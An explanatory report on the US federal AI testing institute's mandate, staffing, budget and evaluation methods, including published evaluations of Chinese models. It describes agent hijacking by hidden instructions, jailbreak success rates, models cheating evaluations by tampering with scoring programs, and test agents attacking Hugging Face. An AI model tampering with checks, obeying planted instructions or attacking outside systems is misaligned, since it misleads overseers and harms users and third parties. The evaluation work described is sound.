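# How the US government's AI safety institute gets its expertise: own staff, national laboratories and outside evaluators

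## The federal institute and its three sources of expertise

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small US government body that tests advanced AI models and helps write voluntary standards for them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has offices in Washington and San Francisco. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Much of the writing about it uses one of these earlier names.

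The institute has about $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It studies models from some of the world's richest companies, on subjects ranging from software break-ins to biological and chemical weapons. A small staff cannot master all of these subjects, so the institute gets some of its expertise from outside, and those who supply it may gain some influence over the findings.

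### Three names since 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023 at the UK's AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit*). The Commerce Department gave it the job of leading the government's work on "AI safety and trust", above all by evaluating the most advanced models (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute would also develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then named Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer (Commerce Department, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

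The new institute was created to help the department carry out its duties under President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week. AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy documents, now lists that order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The institute survived because the next administration chose to keep it and change its purpose.

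Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that change on 3 June 2025, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. "Safety" left the name. CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, with six duties:

- develop guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help industry with voluntary standards;
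- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
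- coordinate evaluation methods and tests with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The new mission kept the testing of advanced models from the 2023 mission but left out the work on authenticating AI content. It also replaced the plan to align work with allied countries' institutes with a plan to resist foreign regulation, although in practice CAISI kept working with its British counterpart. In an opinion piece the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) wrote that the commitment to standards continued but the emphasis had shifted from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao also found Lutnick's wording somewhat contradictory, because the secretary promised in the same statement to hold systems to national-security standards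 and not to limit innovators by them.

The third name reflects a change in vocabulary. President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last modified on 30 September 2026. NIST's page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six duties of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other visible change is that "NIST staff" replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which CAISI was to work with on standards.

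### The seventeen taskings

The institute's workload grew between its second name and its third. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended over 90 federal actions. More than 25 of them name NIST directly, according to NIST's slides for its advisory committee (NIST, 2026). In NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the institute counts seventeen "taskings" as its own and groups them by type: measurement science, coordination between agencies, voluntary standards, security research, national-security evaluations, and analysis of global competition. NIST adds on the same page that the taskings still apply under the new terminology.

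The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives a better idea of the content. The plan puts the institute in the lead on evaluating the national-security risks of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Those risks include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as new kinds of security vulnerability. Most of the other tasks in the committee's account come with partners:

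- with the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, research on how AI systems work inside, how to keep them under human control and how to make them withstand attack;
- with the Department of Homeland Security, better cyber defences for critical infrastructure;
- with the Department of Energy, White House offices and the intelligence agencies, the collection of intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects;
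- with the rest of NIST, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, security standards for data centers that handle sensitive government work.

The plan also recommends that the government recruit top AI researchers into NIST, CAISI and other agencies.

Incident response is another shared task. The plan, as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for NIST, "including CAISI", to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response frameworks cover failures of AI systems. NIST has since issued key practices, in CAISI's name, on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation.

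This list covers work from different professions, such as measuring a model's ability to write exploits, judging whether its chemistry advice would help a poisoner, and tracking Chinese competition. Under the plan, the institute was evidently expected to get some of this expertise from outside.

### Where it sits, and what it cannot do

CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce said in June 2025 that CAISI would "continue to operate within NIST", and NIST (2025) repeated this in slides the same month. The House Science Committee wrote in January 2026 that CAISI was "established within NIST". On its current careers page, NIST describes CAISI as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director". The Associated Press called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but none of these official descriptions gives it independent status.

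CAISI reports directly to NIST's director, which sets it apart from NIST's established laboratories, and NIST presents CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory as separate programs. "Independent" may have been meant to convey this separation. But NIST's director, Arvind Raman, is also an under secretary of commerce, as NIST's *Our Leadership Team* shows. According to ExecutiveGov, he has also been CAISI's acting director since its last director resigned, so in that role he reports to himself.

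The institute cannot require developers to submit models for testing, and it cannot delay or block a release. NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory agency". The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements. If the institute finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, brief other agencies or publish, but any further action is up to others.

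President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not change this. It set up a process for developers to give the government early access to powerful models, but a clause quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) bars reading the order as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Regulation would have to come from Congress. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal summary, gives the access period as up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts.

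According to the same summary, the institute's parent had only a small part in the design. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to draw up the framework and a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. Commerce, through NIST, was one of the offices they had to consult. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) appeared, so outsiders could not check what role, if any, the institute had.

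Congress has considered establishing a body like this by law. The House Science Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in 2024, and its January 2026 paper still says that the bill "would authorize" a similar center. The institute was set up through announcements by two commerce secretaries on behalf of two presidents, which helps explain how its name and purpose could change so quickly.

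### Evaluation and red-teaming

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards work. The tester sets the tasks, conditions and scoring in advance so that results can be compared across models. In red-teaming, the tester tries to make a system fail or misbehave, changing tactics in response to what the system does.

The institute's own staff have tested AI agents for hijacking. An AI agent is a model that acts in software on a user's behalf, for instance by reading email and editing files. An attacker can hide an instruction in a message or document that the agent will read during an ordinary task, hoping the agent will obey it instead of the user. According to NIST, the staff tested for this by building a replica of the Google Workspace office suite from scratch and using language models to fill it with thousands of realistic user files. They described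 their first experiments in January 2025, when the institute was still called AISI, and released an improved version of the evaluation code.

An evaluation with a fixed set of hidden instructions measures how often those instructions succeed, but real attackers also try others. NIST warns in its slides that security benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. The institute therefore built an automated red-teaming system that uses evolutionary search, which keeps the more successful attacks, varies them and tries again. The system measures how much of this effort it takes to exploit each model. NIST reports that it found strong attacks against leading models and that Chinese models were more vulnerable than American ones.

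Software engineers can build a test like that without access to classified information. But testing whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent or a nuclear device requires people who know the right answers, some of which are classified.

### Staff, national laboratories and outside bodies

The institute's own staff work in six small teams, according to NIST's careers page. Agent Security red-teams AI agents. Cyber tests models for offensive skills such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Chem/Bio measures what models can do in chemistry and biology, including designing biological molecules. Frontier Assessment compares American and foreign systems and works with developers on pre-release tests. Applied Systems studies AI in real use and checks whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. Partnerships handles agreements and guidelines. All employees must be US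 citizens. None of the six teams was hiring when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026.

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are the second source of expertise. Contractors run nearly all of them, and several work on nuclear weapons. The House Science Committee credits the department's Office of Science with some of the country's best technical expertise in AI and notes that it funds classified research. The laboratories at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore have three of the world's fastest supercomputers. These resources complement the institute, whose mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. The laboratories also have partnerships with leading American AI companies.

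The third source is a mix of other agencies, contractors, nonprofits and universities. The institute chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, through which specialists from across the government help to test models. According to NIST, the taskforce's members in March 2026 were the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Outside government, the institute has research and data agreements with organizations including the company Scale AI, the nonprofits METR, RAND and SecureBio, and several universities. These agreements give it access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. It can also draw on a consortium of more than 290 organizations.

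The institute has relied on outsiders from the start. NIST (2023) called for consortium members the day after the founding announcement and described the consortium as "a core element" of the new body. More recently, a partnership with Scale AI produced DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, which Scale published in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

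These sources overlap. The Department of Energy sits on TRAINS, so scientists at a national laboratory may reach the institute through another agency, and most of those scientists work for a contractor. For any test, it is more useful to ask who employs the experts and who can tell them what to report.

### Capacity and independence

Capacity is what the institute can do with its staff, skills, computing power, access to models and speed. A shortage of one can waste the others. A biologist gets little done without a test environment, and a supercomputer is no help with a model that the developer has not shared. Anyone with the hardware can download and test an "open-weight" model, which is one whose trained parameters the developer has published. CAISI could therefore assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as open-weight in June 2026, without asking for permission, but it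 needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. Speed matters most for unreleased models, because findings that arrive after the release can no longer inform it.

Independence is the freedom to choose tests, reach findings and report them without control by an interested party, so the term means little unless it is clear who that party is.

When critics of the industry call for independent evaluation, they usually mean independence from developers. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complains that claims about AI safety "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is an overstatement, since the institute runs its own tests, but a vendor that hopes for another contract does have a reason to be lenient. Even full independence from developers does not guarantee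 the capacity to test models. New York State's own testing program, launched in November 2026, has more than 80 scientists and the computers of a $500 million public-private partnership, but according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, its researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly.

Independence from political leaders protects findings that embarrass the administration or a company it favours. Independence from suppliers of expertise depends on whether the institute can check their work. If a contractor writes a chemistry benchmark and the institute has no chemist who can judge the questions, the contractor in effect decides what counts as dangerous.

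The institute shows that a body can have one of these and lack another. Its budget is public money, so no developer can punish an unwelcome result by cancelling a contract. But two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics in the ABC News story fear that findings could be softened in deference to the industry. The officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions, so the account is not firmly established. If it is right, hiring more government scientists would add capacity without reducing the institute's exposure to political pressure. Having vendors chosen by the developers run the tests would reduce the White House's influence over them but increase the companies' influence.

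## What evaluating frontier models requires and costs

Suppose the institute wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal group with modest technical skills break into a hospital's computer network. A computer can run the test unattended. Most of the labour comes before and after the run and requires people from several professions.

### From threat model to report

Evaluators begin with a threat model, a written account of who might do harm, how they would do it and where a model could help them. The criminals in this example may already be able to buy stolen passwords but not to find unknown flaws in the hospital's software. A model that helps only with passwords would then add little, so the test should focus on whether the model can help find flaws. Evaluators call the ability a model adds "uplift". Writing a threat model takes almost no computing power, but it requires people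 who know how attacks happen, such as investigators of past break-ins and intelligence analysts, or weapons scientists if the subject is a nerve agent.

Specialists then turn the threat model into tasks. For the hospital, a security expert builds a small copy of the network, plants a flaw in it and breaks in herself to confirm that the task is possible. She also writes a scoring program, which might check whether the model has retrieved a secret string of characters from a protected file. Chemistry and biology tasks are harder to score automatically because someone has to judge whether a written answer would work in practice. The testers should keep the tasks private, since a model trained on the answers can repeat them without having the skill. This stage needs only ordinary servers, and the main constraint is the experts' time.

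The institute may not have those experts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of the institute's work in May 2026, expects the institute to develop tests for risks from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons with agencies that know the subject, such as the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. Some risks have no dependable test yet. IFP considers detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, an open research problem.

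A language model only produces text, so engineers have to build software, known as scaffolding, that lets it act. The scaffolding gives the model its task, runs each command the model writes on a test machine, returns the output, and repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or cost. Each attempt needs a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer), so that nothing left from one attempt can help the next. Security engineers also have to isolate these machines from real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Representative Jay Obernolte cited the attack at a hearing that month as proof of how urgent the institute's mission was, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

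A low score may come from a poor set-up rather than a weak model. IFP notes that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up in which a model performs best. Machine-learning engineers change the instructions, tools and limits, then run the tasks again, which multiplies the computing costs. With 100 tasks, five set-ups and ten attempts at each task, one model needs 5,000 runs. These would cost $50,000 at an assumed $10 a run, or $500,000 for long tasks at $100 a run. For a commercial model, most of this is the developer's usage fees. For an open-weight model, the tester has to own or rent enough specialized chips to run it.

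Someone then has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it reached a solution by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. A model can also score a false success by finding the solution online or tampering with the scoring program. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research post by the institute on NIST's website, discusses this problem. False failures occur when, for example, a test server crashes or the model refuses a request it was able to carry out. Such a refusal is useful evidence about the model's safeguards but not about its ability. A second language model can sort the transcripts at some extra computing cost, but a security expert still has to decide the doubtful cases.

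Judging the corrected result takes statistics as well as knowledge of the subject. If the model succeeds in 30 of 100 independent attempts at a task, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 22% to 40%. The evaluators compare that range with the results of older models and of people working without a model. They then return to the threat model and ask whether a 30% chance of finding a flaw would give these criminals something they lack, and whether the hospital would notice the failed attempts first. The final report should explain these judgements as well as give the scores, but it has to leave out details that would help an attacker.

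### What Congress has provided

Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. The amount appears in the joint explanatory statement, in which congressional negotiators set out how agencies should use the money in a spending law. Federal Budget IQ, which covers federal spending, quotes the statement as directing "no less than $55,000,000" to AI work at NIST, and the institute's money is part of that total. House members cite the same two amounts in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) and ask for more. The institute also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop, so its appropriation stayed flat while its duties grew.

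The institute also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, both now over, and so puts the institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the same figure. The loan predates the name CAISI and was mainly for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and developing good practice, a narrower purpose than the institute's current mission.

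NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million, an increase of $16 million over a base of $11 million. This is the only program increase in the submission, which would cut NIST's overall budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research on frontier models and published evaluations of them.

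The increase would create 34 positions, with titles that largely match the stages of an evaluation. They include five AI evaluations scientists, five AI research scientists, two senior specialists in offensive cyber work and three computer scientists. The list has no biologist, and only the two "physical scientists" could be chemists. NIST apparently expects to get most of its expertise on biological and chemical weapons from elsewhere.

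In return for the increase, NIST promises to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. If the increase paid only for the four extra reports in 2027, each would cost about $4 million, but the money would also pay for research and better testing methods. The target is for published reports, but the institute had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

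Congress had not approved the increase by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its bill covering the Commerce Department to the full House on 15 May, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), lists the request for the institute as $28 million rather than $27 million. It also compares NIST's overall request with the House bill, which would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $725 million. A larger institute would therefore have to compete with the rest of the agency for less money.

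By 24 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin. A stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, kept agencies funded largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) described another stopgap as the most likely next step.

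The White House budget office has since sent Congress a list of exceptions for a stopgap funding bill lasting until 31 March 2027. The summary of that list in Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) mentions submarines, missile defence and NASA's Moon program but not the institute. If Congress passes this stopgap without an exception for the institute, half of fiscal 2027 will pass before there is new money for the 34 positions. A separate House bill would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

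### The Institute for Progress costing

IFP estimated what it would cost the institute to carry out its duties properly. It grouped the tasks in the AI Action Plan and in Secretary Lutnick's 2025 announcement into four workstreams and estimated how many staff each would need. It consulted members of leading evaluation organizations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK's institute.

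The result was two budgets. A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year. It could test new American and foreign models for the main risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, backdoors and Chinese propaganda, and could write basic standards. It would have little time for industry or foreign partners, and none for joint research with DARPA or for bringing AI incidents into industry's response standards. An "equipped" center would cost $84 million and could carry out every task. Its four workstreams account for $52 million of that:

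- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards;
- $13.7 million to monitor the field and run the evaluations;
- $10.2 million to distribute findings, shape international standards and work with industry;
- $3.5 million to bring AI expertise into government.

Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing make up the remaining $32 million.

Some of IFP's assumptions lower the total. It expects a set of tests to last many years before needing a major update, which would free the engineers who built it for other work. This looks optimistic for tests of ability, because a task that every new model completes can no longer be used to distinguish between them. IFP also leaves much of the work on general capabilities to industry and some of the work on weapons to other agencies. The $84 million is therefore not the full public cost of these evaluations. The Department of Energy,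 for example, would have to pay for its own scientists' time.

IFP published the cost estimate as part of an argument for more money. It notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, which shows that the sum is small by military standards but not that the institute needs it. IFP also notes that the administration's $27 million request is close to IFP's limited scenario, but this is only weak support for the estimate because IFP already knew the request when it published.

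### How many people the money supports

The model's ratios convert a budget into a rough number of staff. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, near the top of the government's general pay scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal operations, which gives about $350,000 per person. Other overhead adds 10%, bringing the figure to $385,000. Contracts and grants add 10% of that amount ($38,500) and computing adds 8% ($30,800), for a total of about $454,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million supports about 22 people, $15 million about 33 and $84 million about 185.

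IFP's calculation uses a single rate for all staff, which IFP acknowledges overstates the cost of administrative staff and understates that of senior technical hires. NIST plans on lower pay than IFP assumes, with an average salary of about $146,000 for the 34 positions in its request. At that salary and with IFP's other ratios, each person would cost about $340,000, and $10 million would support 29 people.

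NIST's AI program as a whole, however, had $56 million in fiscal 2026 for 82 full-time equivalents (one equals one person working full time for a year). That is about $683,000 per full-time equivalent, including grants, contracts and equipment. At this average, $10 million would support only about 15 people.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per person | $10 million | $15 million | $27 million | $84 million |
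|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's salary and ratios | $454,000 | 22 | 33 | 59 | 185 |
| NIST's planned average salary, IFP's ratios | $340,000 | 29 | 44 | 79 | 247 |
| Average for NIST's AI program, fiscal 2026 | $683,000 | 15 | 22 | 40 | 123 |

The flat rate also ties the computing budget to the number of staff, although computing costs depend on how many models the institute tests and how long the tasks run. On a $10 million budget, IFP's 8% comes to about $680,000 a year. That would cover 13 rounds of 5,000 runs at $10 a run, but only one round at $100 a run. An institute could therefore have enough engineers to design a thorough test but too little money to run it on every important model.

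IFP's model and NIST's plan differ most in how much they spend on outside help. Contracts and grants make up about 8% of the total in IFP's model. In NIST's $16 million increase, outside services, research contracts and grants make up $5.9 million, or 37%, compared with $5.1 million for the new staff's pay and benefits. Some of the outside services may be computing, which the request doesn't list separately. Even so, NIST seems to plan to buy a large part of the institute's new capacity from outside rather than hire staff to provide it.

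An official headcount would show which estimate is closest, but NIST's budget submission gives staff numbers only for the AI program as a whole. Transformer says only that the UK's institute has more than three times as many staff. The 34 new positions fit IFP's rate fairly well. Added to the 22 existing staff, they make 56, and the table gives 59 for a budget of $27 million.

Some of those 22 people would work in leadership or support rather than evaluate models. If the budgets for IFP's four workstreams cover staff at $350,000 per person, they fund about 149 of the 185 people in an equipped center. The rest, roughly one in five, would work in leadership or support. At the same proportion, a staff of 22 would have about 18 people for the institute's six teams, or three per team.

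## Hiring technical staff into the institute

Each team has about three people, so a single appointment or resignation can determine whether the institute can run a particular test. Federal rules limit whom it can appoint, how quickly and at what salary.

### Appointment routes

Most federal jobs belong to the competitive service. For these jobs, an agency advertises the post, scores the applicants, gives military veterans an advantage and chooses from the highest scorers. These rules were originally meant to stop officials from handing jobs to people they knew. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from a think tank allied with the Trump administration, blames them for slow and inflexible recruitment.

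Direct-hire authority lets the institute avoid much of this. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, allows agencies to skip the scoring when there is a severe shortage of suitable candidates or a critical need to hire. According to Mahmood, OPM has approved direct hiring for technical AI jobs through 2028.

The institute used this authority in *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a CAISI job notice for the team that compares American and foreign models. Applicants had to send a résumé of no more than two pages and show experience in machine learning or software engineering, which a degree could not replace. Veterans received no preference, but federal employees who had lost their jobs elsewhere could claim priority. NIST could fill other vacancies from the same applicants.

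The post offers less security than an established civil service job. NIST can extend the appointment to four years without a new competition. It may also impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the employee "advances the public interest". The agency can consider its own needs and interests in that decision as well as the employee's work.

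Two other routes suit candidates the institute has already identified. The first is the excepted service, which includes Schedule A and Schedule B and lets an agency recruit a particular candidate without most of the competitive procedures. The second is a senior-level (SL) or senior scientific (ST) post, which NIST can create. IFP recommends either route for senior researchers and team leaders because both allow pay above the ordinary federal ceiling.

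The citizenship rule applies to all employees, so the institute cannot employ the many foreign researchers who work at American universities and AI companies. Staff who handle classified information also need a security clearance. An agency must sponsor the application, and investigators then examine the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take months. Much evaluation work does not require a clearance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal for a new research center under the Commerce Department. One exception is a test of whether a model can reveal a particular secret, because the tester has to know the secret.

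### The pay gap

The General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, was capped at $195,200 in 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the federal cap in total compensation, and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. At the 2025 cap, that is about $390,000 for a new PhD and at least $976,000 for a senior researcher. Paying one senior researcher at the industry rate would use almost a tenth of the institute's annual appropriation, before benefits or computing.

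Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies at more than $500,000, using data from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. This pay often includes company shares, which can lose value, and the comparison with government salaries leaves out federal pensions and other benefits. Accounting for both would narrow the gap but would probably not close it.

Bonuses help only a little. An agency can add up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, but total pay for General Schedule employees could not exceed $250,600 in 2025. An engineer at the salary ceiling could receive the full 25%, for a total of $244,000. For the same engineer, the limit would reduce a 50% bonus to about $55,000. OPM can raise the limit for individual jobs through "critical position pay". Recruits may also have to sell shares in AI companies to avoid a conflict of interest.

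The average salary NIST plans for its 34 new positions is well below the ceiling. That might be enough for people early in their careers. But for the more senior of the two grades in its job notice, CAISI required experience designing AI research methods or software systems and leading technical teams, which is the kind of experience companies pay most for.

The institute has nevertheless recruited some of them. Transformer says the institute's technical staff is widely considered among the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many senior industry researchers have sought university posts at much lower salaries so that they can choose their research questions and publish their findings. The institute could compete for these researchers, but it has little to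 offer them while it is not publishing its research.

### Borrowed staff and tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, he wanted the institute to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government rather than a whole career.

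The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in technical jobs at federal agencies for one or two years. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. OPM handles the recruitment centrally, which could spare a small body like the institute some work. But the agencies pay the fellows' full salaries, so the program does not solve a budget problem. Mahmood suggests that Congress provide $50 million so that OPM can cover a third of the cost.

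Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), an agency can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers and share the cost with the home employer. The institute can use this to bring in a professor who doesn't want to give up a permanent job. The act doesn't cover staff at AI companies, which employ much of the talent the institute needs. The Pentagon has a separate exchange program for private-sector staff, and Mahmood wants Congress to extend it to AI jobs in other agencies.

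Other agencies can also lend employees, an arrangement called a detail. In a "non-reimbursable" detail, the home agency keeps paying the salary, so a biosecurity specialist from the Department of Homeland Security could help the institute at almost no cost to it. However, her own agency could recall her and would still decide whether to promote her. IFP regards details and IPA assignments as stopgaps that could not supply enough staff even for its "limited" $26 million center.

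The institute also takes guest researchers. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST called in December for AI experts to join through federal hiring, guest-researcher arrangements or collaborations with nonprofits. It was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and computational and structural biologists. The Applied Systems team takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, through which the National Academies place scientists in federal research groups.

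A short stay suits a research project with a clear end, such as developing a new way of scoring a test, better than it suits routine testing. If a fellow on a one-year term needs four months to learn the institute's software and get a clearance, she has only eight months left to work on classified tests.

### Six teams without vacancies

NIST has since stopped recruiting for all six of the institute's teams. It gives no reason on its careers page, but a lack of money is a plausible one, since Congress has not yet funded the 34 new positions.

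Some of the existing teams' work goes beyond testing models for dangerous skills. Agent Security also studies how attackers corrupt training data. Frontier Assessment builds software for running large tests quickly and works out how to measure partial progress on tasks that models cannot yet finish. Applied Systems measures how much AI improves productivity.

NIST does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons in its descriptions of the six teams, although the AI Action Plan gives the institute the lead in evaluating the risks from both.

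### The published evaluations

By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that a refusal would not hide what the model could do. The institute has published only a small part of this work. Five of the published reports cover Chinese models:

| Models | Published | Main tests | Main result |
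|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Behind in performance and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks and a cost comparison | About eight months behind the American frontier |
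| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | July 2026 | Exploit writing and a simulated network attack | Well behind the best American models in cyber |

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The staff also tested whether agents could be hijacked. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

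The staff then tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. With it, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

Later reports gave that message less support. In 2025 the institute had found an American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on cost. The staff were evidently able to publish some results that favoured a Chinese developer.

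The estimate of an eight-month lag comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance. The staff estimate ability and difficulty from the results of many models on many tasks, then convert ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success should be about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

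The staff rate each model's overall ability with a single number, which hides differences between skills. They give equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and other weights would change the ranking of models with uneven abilities. For example, GLM-5.2 matched an American model about six months old in overall ability, but in cyber it matched one about four months old.

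V4 Pro was level with American models that were about two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private software test that the institute's staff wrote, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. V4 Pro's training data may have included answers to public tests, or the model may be worse at the kind of work PortBench involves. The staff had committed to their benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

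CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most informative about method. The staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers. They first reproduced the developer's scores on two public benchmarks to check that they had set it up correctly. They also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower.

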